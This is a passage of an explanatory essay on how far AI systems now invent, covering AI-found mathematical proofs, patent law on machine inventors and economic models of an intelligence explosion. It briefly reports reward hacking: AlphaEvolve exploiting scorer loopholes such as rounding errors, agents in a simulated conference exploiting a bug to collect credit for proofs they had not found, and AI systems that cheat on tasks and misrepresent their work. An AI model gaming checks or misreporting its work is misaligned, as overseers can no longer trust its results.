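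People also had to keep fixing the scorer. In late 2025, Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, and three colleagues used AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. They found that it sometimes earned a high score for a worthless answer by exploiting a loophole in the scorer, such as a rounding error. They had to notice this and write a stricter scorer.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

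AlphaEvolve works best on problems where a score can improve gradually. A search for a proof has less to guide it, because an almost complete proof may be useless. Language models nevertheless began to settle well-known open problems in 2026. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, dates the start to May, when OpenAI announced that one of its models had resolved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

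The next result was much larger. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about 90 years mathematicians had not known whether a smooth flow could break down into a singularity, a point where the speed becomes infinite within a finite time. A much simpler equation shows how that can happen. If a speed *v* starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to *v*², then after *t* seconds it is:

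*v* = 1 ÷ (1 − *t*)

The speed is 2 after half a second, 10 after 0.9 seconds, and infinite after one second. The Navier–Stokes equations contain a term that can cause similar self-reinforcing growth, and another for viscosity, the fluid's internal friction, which smooths the flow out. The puzzle was whether viscosity always prevents a singularity, where the speed becomes infinite. Real water consists of molecules and never reaches infinite speed, so a singularity would mean that the equations had stopped describing it. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, with $1 million for each solution.

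On 8 September 2026 OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced that an internal system had proved that singularities can form. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, the company first set nearly 100 agents to work on the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, and got a result after about 50 hours. It then put some 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes, and they produced a proof in 88 hours, exchanging 2.7 million messages. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours is equivalent to one agent working continuously for about a century. Another model spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

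Genewein and colleagues describe the result as a proof for the "forced" problem, in which something outside the fluid pushes on it. The Clay Institute accepts a breakdown of that kind if the force is smooth, but mathematicians would find one without a force more striking. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, claimed to have proved a breakdown without a force in a 79-page paper in November. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that nobody outside their team had checked the proof, and a numerical certificate on which it depends was still unpublished.

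Mathematicians mostly accept OpenAI's proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called it by a wide margin the most important proof an AI model had found, if it held up, and said the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in it. They have had more trouble learning from it. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, one of Tao's partners in the AlphaEvolve work, said of the 166-page manuscript, "The paper is not written for humans," but he thought it could help the field after serious rewriting. James Maynard of Oxford found it very difficult to get any understanding from it.

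People chose this problem, and rivalry seems to have influenced the choice. OpenAI began on 1 September, after hearing rumours that Alpöge and Buckmaster had solved a related problem, which turned out to concern the Euler equations with a force. Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL in Lausanne, told NPR that everyone had expected Navier–Stokes to be the next Millennium problem to fall. The machines therefore started with a problem that mathematicians had spent years preparing but had not solved. The agents seem to have produced the proof itself, under the direction of OpenAI's staff. Without a full record of the run, it is hard to say how much that direction contributed.

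Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a statement on 11 September about "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. Maynard, one of the signatories, thought the episode could have shown how well people and AI work together but had instead become a "scrappy, messy battle".

### Seven hundred manuscripts

A month later OpenAI released a batch of 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results. The batch is better evidence about the machines' share of the work than the Navier–Stokes proof, because most of it came from one fixed procedure in which OpenAI's staff posed about 4,000 problems to the model and let it run. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* put the average computation per result at about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a service that ordinary subscribers can buy.

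Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that some results, including two of the most prominent, were exceptions to the procedure, and that a person had edited one of these for readability. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten groups, and it did not publish its prompts, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Because a prompt can contain a hint, outsiders cannot yet be sure that the model worked unaided.

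Set against 4,000 problems, 372 groups is a success rate of about 9%, though a group does not always match one problem and OpenAI left out results it thought too minor. Somebody has to tell the successes from the failures, which is why the checking matters so much:

| What was claimed or done | How far anyone has checked it |
|---|---|
| Main results with a Lean version | About 42%, soon after the release |
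| Manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew the next day | 3, because of a sign error in one of them |
| Manuscripts that OpenAI revised | 14, for faults in proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations |
| "Hundreds" of open questions solved | An independent group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted gave this description but did not endorse the results |

The first of these figures comes from Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). The 719 in the title is the number of manuscripts left after the withdrawals. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers for years?* took the figures for withdrawals and revisions from Retraction Watch, a website that tracks corrections to research. Lean catches errors such as a wrong sign, but it does not check whether someone had already proved the same result in 1974 or whether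 the result would interest anyone.

The major claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is for computers to find even approximate answers to certain problems, and an answer to a 1940s question about operator algebras. To check most such claims, specialists have to read the argument or wait for the Lean version. Several hundred results arrived on one day, so there may not be enough specialists.

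### The Riemann hypothesis

One result in the October batch turned out to be a stepping stone. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about how prime numbers such as 2, 3, 5 and 7 thin out among larger numbers. There are 455,052,511 primes below 10 billion, and the best simple formula overestimates that count by only about 3,100. The formula's possible error for much larger numbers depends on where the zeta function equals zero. Riemann proposed that all the zeros that matter have a real part (the ordinary part of a complex number) of exactly ½. If he was right, the error in the count of primes below *x* would stay close to the square root of *x* or less.

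OpenAI's model produced a claimed proof that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above ⅞, which is a much weaker statement than the full Riemann hypothesis. For the number of primes below 10<sup>24</sup>, it allows an error of very roughly 10<sup>21</sup>, while the full hypothesis allows about 10<sup>12</sup>. But the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said in Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* that he had never expected to see even this in his lifetime.

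On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had proved the whole hypothesis. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean with a four-page note. A day later Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. (Mathlib is the shared library of mathematics that people have written in Lean.) The volunteers had to rule out several ways in which the code could run perfectly and still fail to prove the hypothesis:

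1. The code might prove something subtly different. They isolated Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted beforehand, and used two tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.
2. The release might not work as described. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same proof.
3. Lean itself might have a bug. They ran the proof through several checkers by different programmers in different languages. Two of these come with a mathematical proof that they cannot accept a false result.
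4. The code might interfere with the checker. They tested an inert copy that could not run any instructions.

The last two precautions look sensible after the simulated conference in which AI agents exploited a bug to collect credit for proofs they had not found. The certificate covers the original hypothesis but not the generalised version that Alpöge says his method also proves.

Levent Alpöge's account of the work, quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), credits Claude with some of the most inventive steps. Mathematicians had long ago proved a similar hypothesis in a setting where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. One of those proofs, by Sergei Stepanov, uses multiplicity, the number of times a polynomial has the same root. For example, the polynomial (*x* − 2)³ has the root 2 three times, and differentiating it reveals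 this. Nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number such as 12, so the method seemed useless for ordinary primes.

Alpöge had seen two ideas work together in a simplified case and steered the project towards a similar situation. They then needed a substitute for multiplicity, and looked for it in a long chain of transformations called theta lifts. Claude suggested the chain's length, the square root of the size of the number range under study. Alpöge called this the line that would make fellow mathematicians fall out of their chairs, and wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

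Alpöge's timeline runs from OpenAI's announcement on 6 October to 16 November, so the proof took about six weeks. It drew on a result from a rival company's machine. Tao had recently speculated that people and AI together might prove the hypothesis by 2050.

Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* presents the proof as "centaur science", in which a person and a machine achieve together what neither could alone. This may be right, but nobody has tested it by having Claude work without Alpöge or with a less able partner. Alpöge is not a typical user, since he won the leading American prize for young mathematicians and had wanted to solve this problem since he was a student. The mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo has also written a draft proof of more than 900 pages without AI, though he says it is far from ready and has a number of problems. If it can be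 repaired, a person could have proved the hypothesis without AI, and Claude's contribution was mainly to get it proved sooner.

Explaining the proof to others has gone badly so far. Alpöge does not yet fully understand the parts that Claude worked out, and warned that his own summary of them "might make zero sense". Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why* quotes Brian Conrad of Stanford calling the release of a proof its author did not fully understand "completely outrageous". Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended the release, borrowing a colleague's image of a library that holds every possible book. He said Alpöge had found the book containing the proof and taken it off the shelf, and he thought the work of understanding it could now begin.

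That work will also bear on the abstraction barrier, the idea that AI trained on human work cannot form new concepts. In a March interview that Williams quotes, Tao said people value the hypothesis partly because they are fairly sure that proving it requires a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. If mathematicians find a new type of mathematics in Claude's part of the proof, it will be hard to argue that the barrier exists. A new connection would fit the view that machines recombine existing human ideas. Williams thinks the proof is too long and rough for anyone to tell yet.

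### Work that no program can check

The discoveries described so far all relied on a simulator, a scorer or a proof checker. Biology has nothing comparable, and it is also harder to establish who did what. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. According to The New York Times, a group in Copenhagen then said that it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

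If the group is right, people had chosen the problem and done much of the work before Claude was involved, although Claude may still have noticed something they had missed. The same dispute could arise wherever scientists discuss unpublished work with a chatbot, because a model can give a scientist back an idea that the scientist had already half expressed. Complete records of the conversations, with the dates on which each side knew what, would reveal this, but a published paper will not. Until somebody compares those records, the enzyme system is poor evidence for premise 4.

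Research on AI falls between mathematics and biology. The experiments run on computers, but no program can determine whether a paper is any good. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers, whose answers the agents could not look up. The agents did the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

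Two papers are a small sample, and authors who have spent months on a question may judge someone else's different answer harshly. Still, the agents failed where one would expect. They could write and run the code, which either works or does not, but fell short in judging which experiments would answer the question and what the results meant.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe a more favourable case, in which an automated system came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference. Workshops usually accept weaker papers than their host conferences, so the two findings are compatible. Chan and colleagues also report that AI systems can sometimes predict better than experts which research ideas will succeed. Choosing among ideas is part of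 choosing a problem, so AI may take over some of that first step too. However, AI systems still cheat on some tasks and misrepresent their work, and GPT-6, a recent OpenAI model, fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

### The inventor in patent law

Courts might seem the natural place to settle whether a machine has invented something. Thaler, who named a neural network as the inventor in his patent applications, calls it DABUS. He said that it had devised a food container with a fractal surface and a lamp that flashes in a pattern likely to attract attention. He applied in many countries, and a few of the outcomes differ in interesting ways:

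| Country | Outcome |
|---|---|
| South Africa, 2021 | The patent office granted a patent. It does not examine whether an invention is new |
| Australia, 2021–2022 | One judge accepted DABUS as an inventor, and an appeal court reversed him |
| United States, 2022 | A federal appeal court held that an inventor must be a human being |
| United Kingdom, 2023 | The Supreme Court held the same |
| Germany, 2024 | The highest civil court allowed an application that named Thaler as the inventor and added that he had caused DABUS to generate the invention |

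The courts based these decisions on the wording of statutes. The British judges, for example, took Thaler's description of what DABUS had done as given, because nobody had challenged it in the proceedings, and decided only whether the Patents Act allowed a machine to be an inventor. Inventors can also own and transfer rights, which a machine cannot. The rulings therefore don't show how inventive DABUS was.

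A harder legal case is when a person uses AI and applies for a patent in their own name. The American test for inventorship is "conception", which courts define as forming a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention" in the inventor's mind. In 1994 an appeal court applied this test to AZT, the first effective drug against HIV. Scientists at the National Institutes of Health had run the tests that showed it worked on the virus in human cells, but the court held that for most of the disputed patents the drug company's scientists were the only inventors, because they had already had the idea. Of the five steps, the law credits proposing a solution and gives little weight to testing it.

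In February 2024 the US patent office advised that a person who used AI could be the inventor if they contributed significantly to the invention, a test it borrowed from the rules for human co-inventors. It withdrew that advice in November 2025. Under its newer guidance, AI systems are tools, like laboratory equipment, and the only test is whether a person conceived the invention.

Applied strictly, this would mean that perhaps nobody conceived a design like the ST5 antenna, because the engineers had no definite idea of its shape until the program produced it, and the program cannot be an inventor. Under an old rule for accidental discoveries, a chemist who makes a new compound by chance can count as having conceived it when she recognises what she has. An engineer who picks out a machine's design and sees why it works might qualify in the same way, but the inventive act would then be recognising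 the design rather than proposing it.

Whatever the courts decide, patents are a bad way to count machines' inventions. Outside South Africa, an applicant who names a machine as the inventor is unlikely to get a patent, so anyone whose AI system has produced an invention has a reason to describe it as their own, and examiners seldom investigate. Mathematical proofs cannot be patented. The Clay Institute faces a similar difficulty with its prize for the Riemann hypothesis. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules dated from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and the institute has not decided whether Alpöge can receive the money.

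### Which steps machines now take

Machines can now propose solutions by themselves, and test them, in mathematics, software and engineering design that runs on a simulator, although the checker is usually an ordinary program that people wrote. Premise 4 is therefore true of those two steps in those fields. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for "anything you can definitely test". Williams thinks the ability might not extend far beyond subjects such as mathematics and coding. These views differ less than they seem to, because much of what people want to invent has no definite test. In drug discovery, for instance, a network picked out halicin, but people still had to try it on bacteria and mice.

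Recognising that a result matters is automatic only when people have chosen the target in advance. Mathematicians already know, for example, that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would matter. No machine in these cases found something nobody was looking for and recognised its importance, as Laennec did with his paper tube.

People chose the problem every time, but this step may matter less than it used to. When each attempt took a mathematician several years, choosing well was a large part of the talent. A company that can try 4,000 problems in one evaluation hardly needs to choose among them, though it still needs a list of good problems, and so far people have written those lists.

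| Case | Choosing the problem | Proposing a solution | Testing it | Recognising that it matters | Keeping and passing it on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST5 antenna | People | Machine | Simulator, then people | People, helped by the score | People |
| AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications | People | Machine | Automatic scorer | Automatic, against a record that people had set | Machine during the search, then people |
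| Navier–Stokes proof | People | Machines, under human direction | Machines and Lean | People, in advance | Machines wrote it up, but people find it hard to learn from |
| The 722 manuscripts | People | Machine, mostly by a fixed procedure | Lean for some, people for the rest | People | Machine wrote them, and people are correcting them |
| Riemann hypothesis | Person | Person and machine | Lean and other checkers, which people ran | People, in advance | Code is public, explanation still missing |
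| Enzyme system | Probably people | Disputed | Not clear | Disputed | People |
| Two unpublished AI papers | People | Machines | Machines ran the experiments | People, who rejected the results | Nothing to pass on |

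## Whether faster thinking means faster invention

Machines can now propose and test solutions in a few fields, but how much sooner an invention arrives depends on how long all the steps take together. Suppose a project takes ten months, with seven months of thinking and three of experiments. A machine that thinks 100 times faster cuts the thinking to about two days, while the experiments take as long as before:

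7 ÷ 100 + 3 = 3.07 months

The project finishes about 3.3 times sooner. A machine that thought a million times faster would hardly improve on this, because the speed-up can never exceed 10 ÷ 3. Duraisamy used the same rule, Amdahl's law, in his argument about bottlenecks in science.

The most that faster thinking can speed up an invention depends on how much of the time is spent thinking. If thinking takes half the time, faster thinking can at most double the pace, and if it takes 90%, the limit is tenfold. Laennec's stethoscope took mostly observation, so faster thinking would have sped it up very little. A mathematical proof is nearly all thinking, so its limit is very high. Nobody has measured how much of the time thinking takes for invention as a whole.

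Better thinking may also shorten the experiments. A researcher who designs them well needs fewer, and a good simulation can replace some of them:

| Experiments in the ten-month project | Total time with thinking 100 times faster | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, at 3 months | 3.07 months | 3.3 times |
| Cut by half | 1.57 months | 6.4 times |
| Cut by nine-tenths | 0.37 months | 27 times |

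Once thinking is fast, nearly all further gains in speed come from running fewer experiments. The search that found the antibiotic halicin shows that this is possible. But researchers first had to train its neural network on results from laboratory tests, so the saving grows only as they reuse what the network has learned.

Faster thinking may add very little in a laboratory whose equipment is already busy all year. If each project needs the equipment for three months, the laboratory finishes four projects a year, and its staff can think about the next project while the current one runs. AI could supply a thousand more ideas without raising that number. It would help only if it led to better choices of project or cut the equipment time each one needs.

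### Weak links in the economy

Economists use a more general version of this arithmetic, in which output depends on many necessary tasks. The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is 0, extra work on one task is useless without more of the others, just as a factory with a thousand engines and four wheels can make only one car. If σ is 1 or more, a large enough gain in a single task can raise output without limit. If σ is between 0 and 1, the scarcest tasks, which economists call weak links, limit how much the others can raise output.

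In 2017 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI. They found that even if AI replaced people in generating ideas, the tasks hardest to improve could still limit growth (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, *Bridging Distant Ideas*, 2026). In their model, growth could become explosive if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a preliminary paper, calculated what would happen if machines could do some tasks infinitely well. If those tasks account for a share *s* of total costs, output is multiplied by:

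(1 ÷ (1 − *s*))<sup>σ ÷ (1 − σ)</sup>

The first two rows of the table use their examples, and the last applies the formula to the ten-month project.

| What machines do infinitely well | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, about 2% of the economy | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| All cognitive work, about a third of the economy | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
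| The thinking in the ten-month project, 70% | 1.7 times | 3.3 times | 37 times |

When σ is 0.5, the formula gives the same answer as Amdahl's law. Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3, so on their figures, infinitely productive cognitive work would enlarge the economy by less than a fifth.

That seems too low as a forecast, because the calculation leaves everyone else's work unchanged. If machines took over all desk work, many of the people who did it would move to the remaining tasks and raise output further. The calculation also covers only existing goods and services, not new inventions.

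In Jones and Tonetti's full model, people and machines produce ideas, ideas improve the machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including those that produce ideas. They based the model's numbers on American economic history since 1950. In that period, machines improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people at the same tasks, so the economy gained by moving work from people to machines. They estimate that if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the later growth in total factor productivity would not have happened.

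They asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated and when, a step they call "heroic". Halving the rate of automation that ChatGPT reported cuts the difference between machines and people from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, so the 87% is much less certain than it looks.

They then ran the model forward under two assumptions. If AI continues the broad historical pattern, economic growth rises from 2% a year to only about 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry did, growth becomes explosive, but not until around 2060, because it explodes only once machines have taken over the last weak links.

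### How quickly the weak links disappear

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* attributes the gap between economists' modest forecasts and AI researchers' dramatic ones mainly to weak links. But economists disagree among themselves. In July 2026, Tom Davidson and three co-authors published a model in which explosive growth is possible despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough. The model covers research on both software and computer hardware.

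Davidson and his co-authors differ from Jones and Tonetti in their assumption about how quickly the set of tasks that only people can do will shrink. Both accept that these tasks are weak links that limit progress while they last. Jones and Tonetti based their pace of automation on the past, which leaves important weak links in place for decades. Davidson and his co-authors examined what happens if automation is faster.

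*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) shows why the pace matters so much. It models AI research as a set of tasks, some of which AI can do, and calculates how much research would be possible with unlimited AI work on those tasks. The table gives this maximum for σ = 0.5, relative to what the same researchers could do without AI.

| Share of tasks that only people can do | Maximum amount of research |
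|---|---|
| 50% | 4 times as much |
| 10% | 100 times as much |
| 1% | 10,000 times as much |

When only a tenth of the tasks need people, researchers can put ten times the effort into each, and there are a tenth as many slow tasks to hold up the rest. Together, these effects multiply the maximum speed of research by 100. If the share of tasks that need people halves every year, the maximum quadruples every year, even though the share never reaches zero. If the share stops falling at 5%, the maximum stays at 400 times its original level. An explosion can therefore happen without full automation, but only if the share keeps falling fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

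Some tasks may remain hard to automate for a long time. Charles Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that computers can do certain calculations extremely fast, but people still decide which calculation to do and which hypothesis to test. People made those choices in all the machine discoveries described above, though this limit may be easing now that a company can try thousands of problems at once.

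### The feedback loop in AI research

AI research is the best test case for these models because most of it happens on computers, the companies doing it can record every step, and the systems it produces can do more of it. Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which better AI systems add to the research workforce, and the larger workforce produces still better systems. This loop could lead to an intelligence explosion without any new chips.

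The workforce could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can produce about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens a day, a token being a short piece of text. In one set of tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on tasks that would take a person a working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives:

10<sup>13</sup> ÷ 500,000 = 20 million researchers

Chan and colleagues estimate a range of 2 million to 200 million. They assume that AI systems as good as expert researchers would cost no more to run than today's systems, and that OpenAI would use all this computing for research instead of selling it to customers.

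Four things could slow the loop: ideas get harder to find, experiments need computing power and data, some tasks are hard to automate, and some steps, such as training a large model, take months. Bloom and colleagues measured the first of these, as a fall in research productivity, in other fields.

To weigh this against a growing workforce, economists use the returns to research effort, *r*. They start from two numbers. One, which they write as λ, measures how much extra researchers speed up progress. If it is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. The other, β, measures how much harder each improvement makes the next one. Then:

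*r* = λ ÷ β

Suppose AI systems do all the research, and doubling software quality has the same effect as doubling the number of researchers. If β is about 1, each doubling of quality multiplies the time needed for the next by 2<sup>1 − *r*</sup>. Chan and colleagues assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on estimates of how fast training is becoming more efficient. The table shows the results.

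| *r* | Change in each doubling time | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Time until the software is 32 times as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | × 1.23 | 4.5 months | 10.3 months | 36 months |
| 1 | None | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 22.5 months |
| 1.4 | × 0.76 | 4.5 months | 1.5 months | 14 months |

If *r* is 0.7, the software keeps improving, but more and more slowly. At 1.4, each doubling takes less time than the last until something else, such as the physical limits of computers, stops the acceleration. Chan and colleagues expect *r* to fall below 1 eventually, though nobody knows how much progress could come first.

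### Estimates of *r*

In 2025 Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* in three areas of AI research from historical data. Their central estimates ran from about 1.2 to 1.9, all above 1, which would mean acceleration. But their 90% ranges were about 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last, for language models, is entirely above 1. An earlier estimate for chess programs was 0.83.

Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates and calculate that full automation would make progress ten times faster within about a year and a half, if nothing else slowed it. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

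The calculation uses a λ of 1.4, so doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. This is hard to believe, because researchers often duplicate one another's work. Tadepalli's model caps λ at 1 for that reason. If λ were 1 and *r* stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take nearly two years instead of a year and a half.

The value of *r* may be high because computing power grew along with the number of AI researchers, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from computers. If so, *r* would be lower when computing power grew slowly. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this, but give reasons why *r* might be higher. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training. And if one brilliant researcher can do what any number of mediocre ones cannot, smarter AI systems could contribute more than the method assumes.

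Tadepalli deals with that last problem by separating two kinds of progress that *r* normally combines. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing. In the usual model, enough first-year computer science students could match a leading AI researcher, which he finds implausible. In his model, an explosion requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough. If only capability improved, the same computers would be spread over more tasks, while if only efficiency improved, progress would still be limited by the tasks people had to do.

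He calculates a separate return for each, and both have to exceed 1:

| Kind of progress | Central estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

An explosion occurred in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. He warns that this figure depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs, so it is not a probability. In his model, learning how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs together.

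The capability estimate may be too optimistic. It relies on data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, about the length of task that AI can complete half the time. Tadepalli assumes that a system can do every research task up to a certain length and none longer. But a short task can still need judgement that AI lacks, as the agents' failure with the two unpublished AI papers suggests.

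### The time each round takes

Equations for the feedback loop usually treat improvement as continuous, but AI developers have to finish one round of work before they can use the result in the next. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of a round the generation time. He shows that capability can approach infinity at a definite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. If every round took three months, there could be only four a year. Improvement could still be enormous if each round brought a larger gain than the last, but capability would remain finite after any number of years.

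Ord does not think anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity. The result matters because a mathematical model that predicts a date for reaching infinity must stop being realistic before that date, and training time is one thing that could prevent the predicted growth. The longest training runs currently take three months or more. Developers can avoid some of that wait by improving an existing AI model instead of training a new one, though nobody knows how much improvement is possible this way.

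A loop can also stall because AI improves only part of the process. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call the result a growth spurt. Suppose a training method splits its computing equally between two calculations, and AI cuts the computing needed for one of them to almost nothing. The method becomes about twice as efficient, then stops improving until someone speeds up the other calculation. Measuring only the part that AI was improving would make progress look explosive for a while.

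### Computing power for experiments

Limited equipment can also slow AI research, because researchers test most new ideas by training a model and seeing whether it does better, which takes a great deal of computing. According to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, only about 10% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to the final training of its models. Most of the rest went to experiments.

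How much this matters depends on how large an experiment must be to be useful. Suppose a company divides its computing equally between one large training run and a set of experiments, and each experiment must be a hundredth the size of the large run to be informative. The company can then do 100 experiments. If a discovery makes all training twice as efficient, the large run can do twice as much training with the same computing, but each experiment must also do twice as much, so twenty million AI researchers would still have to share only 100 experiments.

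On the limited data available, Chan and colleagues conclude that an explosion driven by software alone is not possible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. But researchers can already predict some things about large models from very small ones, and AI might learn to make better predictions. If an experiment a thousandth of the size were enough, the company could run 1,000 of them in place of one large one. Some improvements work only at large scale, however, so small experiments would not reveal them.

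Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to settle the question by studying how AI companies responded when the cost of computing changed relative to the cost of researchers. If companies can easily replace one with the other, a shortage of computing is less serious. Their results were inconclusive. The dispute over computing also limits what we can conclude from Tadepalli's 49%, because his model includes the computing that runs AI researchers but not the computing for their experiments.

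Better AI brings in money that companies can spend on more computers. The loop can also run this way, but more slowly, because data centres and chip factories take time to build. A shortage of computing would therefore delay an explosion more than rule it out.

### Measurements from AI companies

In the most direct measurement of how much research AI now does, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from about 1% in March. "Led" means that Claude did the work with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic sorted its work into 378 categories, weighted each by staff time, and used its own AI models to rate how far AI had automated each one. It published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check the ratings.

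Anthropic has nevertheless found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. The two findings fit together. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) = 1.35

Claude also helps people with some of the other 74% of the research, so the true limit is higher. But a company can automate a quarter of its research and still not come close to doubling the pace of that research.

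Other figures suggest larger gains. In a METR survey, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic gave a self-reported figure of roughly four times in its report on its model Claude Mythos Preview. It also said the amount of code each of its engineers merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Cunningham and colleagues find the size of self-reported gains hard to interpret, though the upward trend is clear. More code is an even weaker sign of faster research, since AI can write long programs where short ones would do.

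Cunningham and colleagues used such reports to estimate whether the loop can sustain itself. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests of AI systems. Their reasoning has three steps:

1. On past trends, each doubling of AI's efficiency has taken about a doubling of research effort.
2. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.
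3. To sustain the loop, those 4.5 points must make AI research about twice as productive, which requires a gain of about 15% per point.

They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since AI agents that write code arrived. At that rate, 4.5 points make research only about 1.5 times as productive, so the loop still depends on companies adding people and computers. The authors say the gain has been rising and could soon pass the threshold.

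Every step of the calculation is rough. It assumes that AI companies' research effort has been tripling each year, but OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is now growing faster than assumed but efficiency is not, each doubling of effort produces less progress, and the gain per point would have to be higher than 15%. The work is independent of the AI companies, since METR supported it and employs its lead author, but most of the evidence about the productivity of the companies' staff comes from the companies themselves.

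### More code and more papers

Outside AI companies, people have produced much more work with AI's help, but the results of that work have grown more slowly. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180%. Software releases rose by only 30%, and there was no corresponding increase in downloads.

This roughly fits Amdahl's law. If coding goes 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, releases rise by 30% when coding makes up about 36% of the work. The rest might include deciding what to build, reviewing the code and fixing what users complain about. The missing downloads are a different problem, because users have limited time for new software. Some of the extra releases may also have been less useful than the ones programmers would have made anyway.

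Scientific papers show a similar pattern. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a study of papers published between 1980 and 2025, in which natural scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not. The range of topics shrank by 4.6%. Scientists who adopted AI may already have been more productive, so AI probably did not cause the whole difference. The narrower range suggests that researchers go where data are plentiful and AI works best. Many people would then look for some possible inventions while nobody looked for others, as in Price's image of blindfolded men reaching for apples.

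Bazzichi and colleagues offer an economic reason why faster research might also become less ambitious. In their model, a company chooses whether to combine ideas from closely related fields or distant ones. Distant combinations fail more often but produce bigger advances, and a successful company earns profits until a competitor replaces its product. AI makes distant combinations easier, so at first companies attempt more of them. But AI also helps competitors, so a successful company has less time to profit. Beyond a certain level of automation, under some conditions, companies go back to small improvements. Inventions would then be more frequent but less important. Bazzichi and colleagues have not tested this theoretical result on real companies.

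### Medicine and materials

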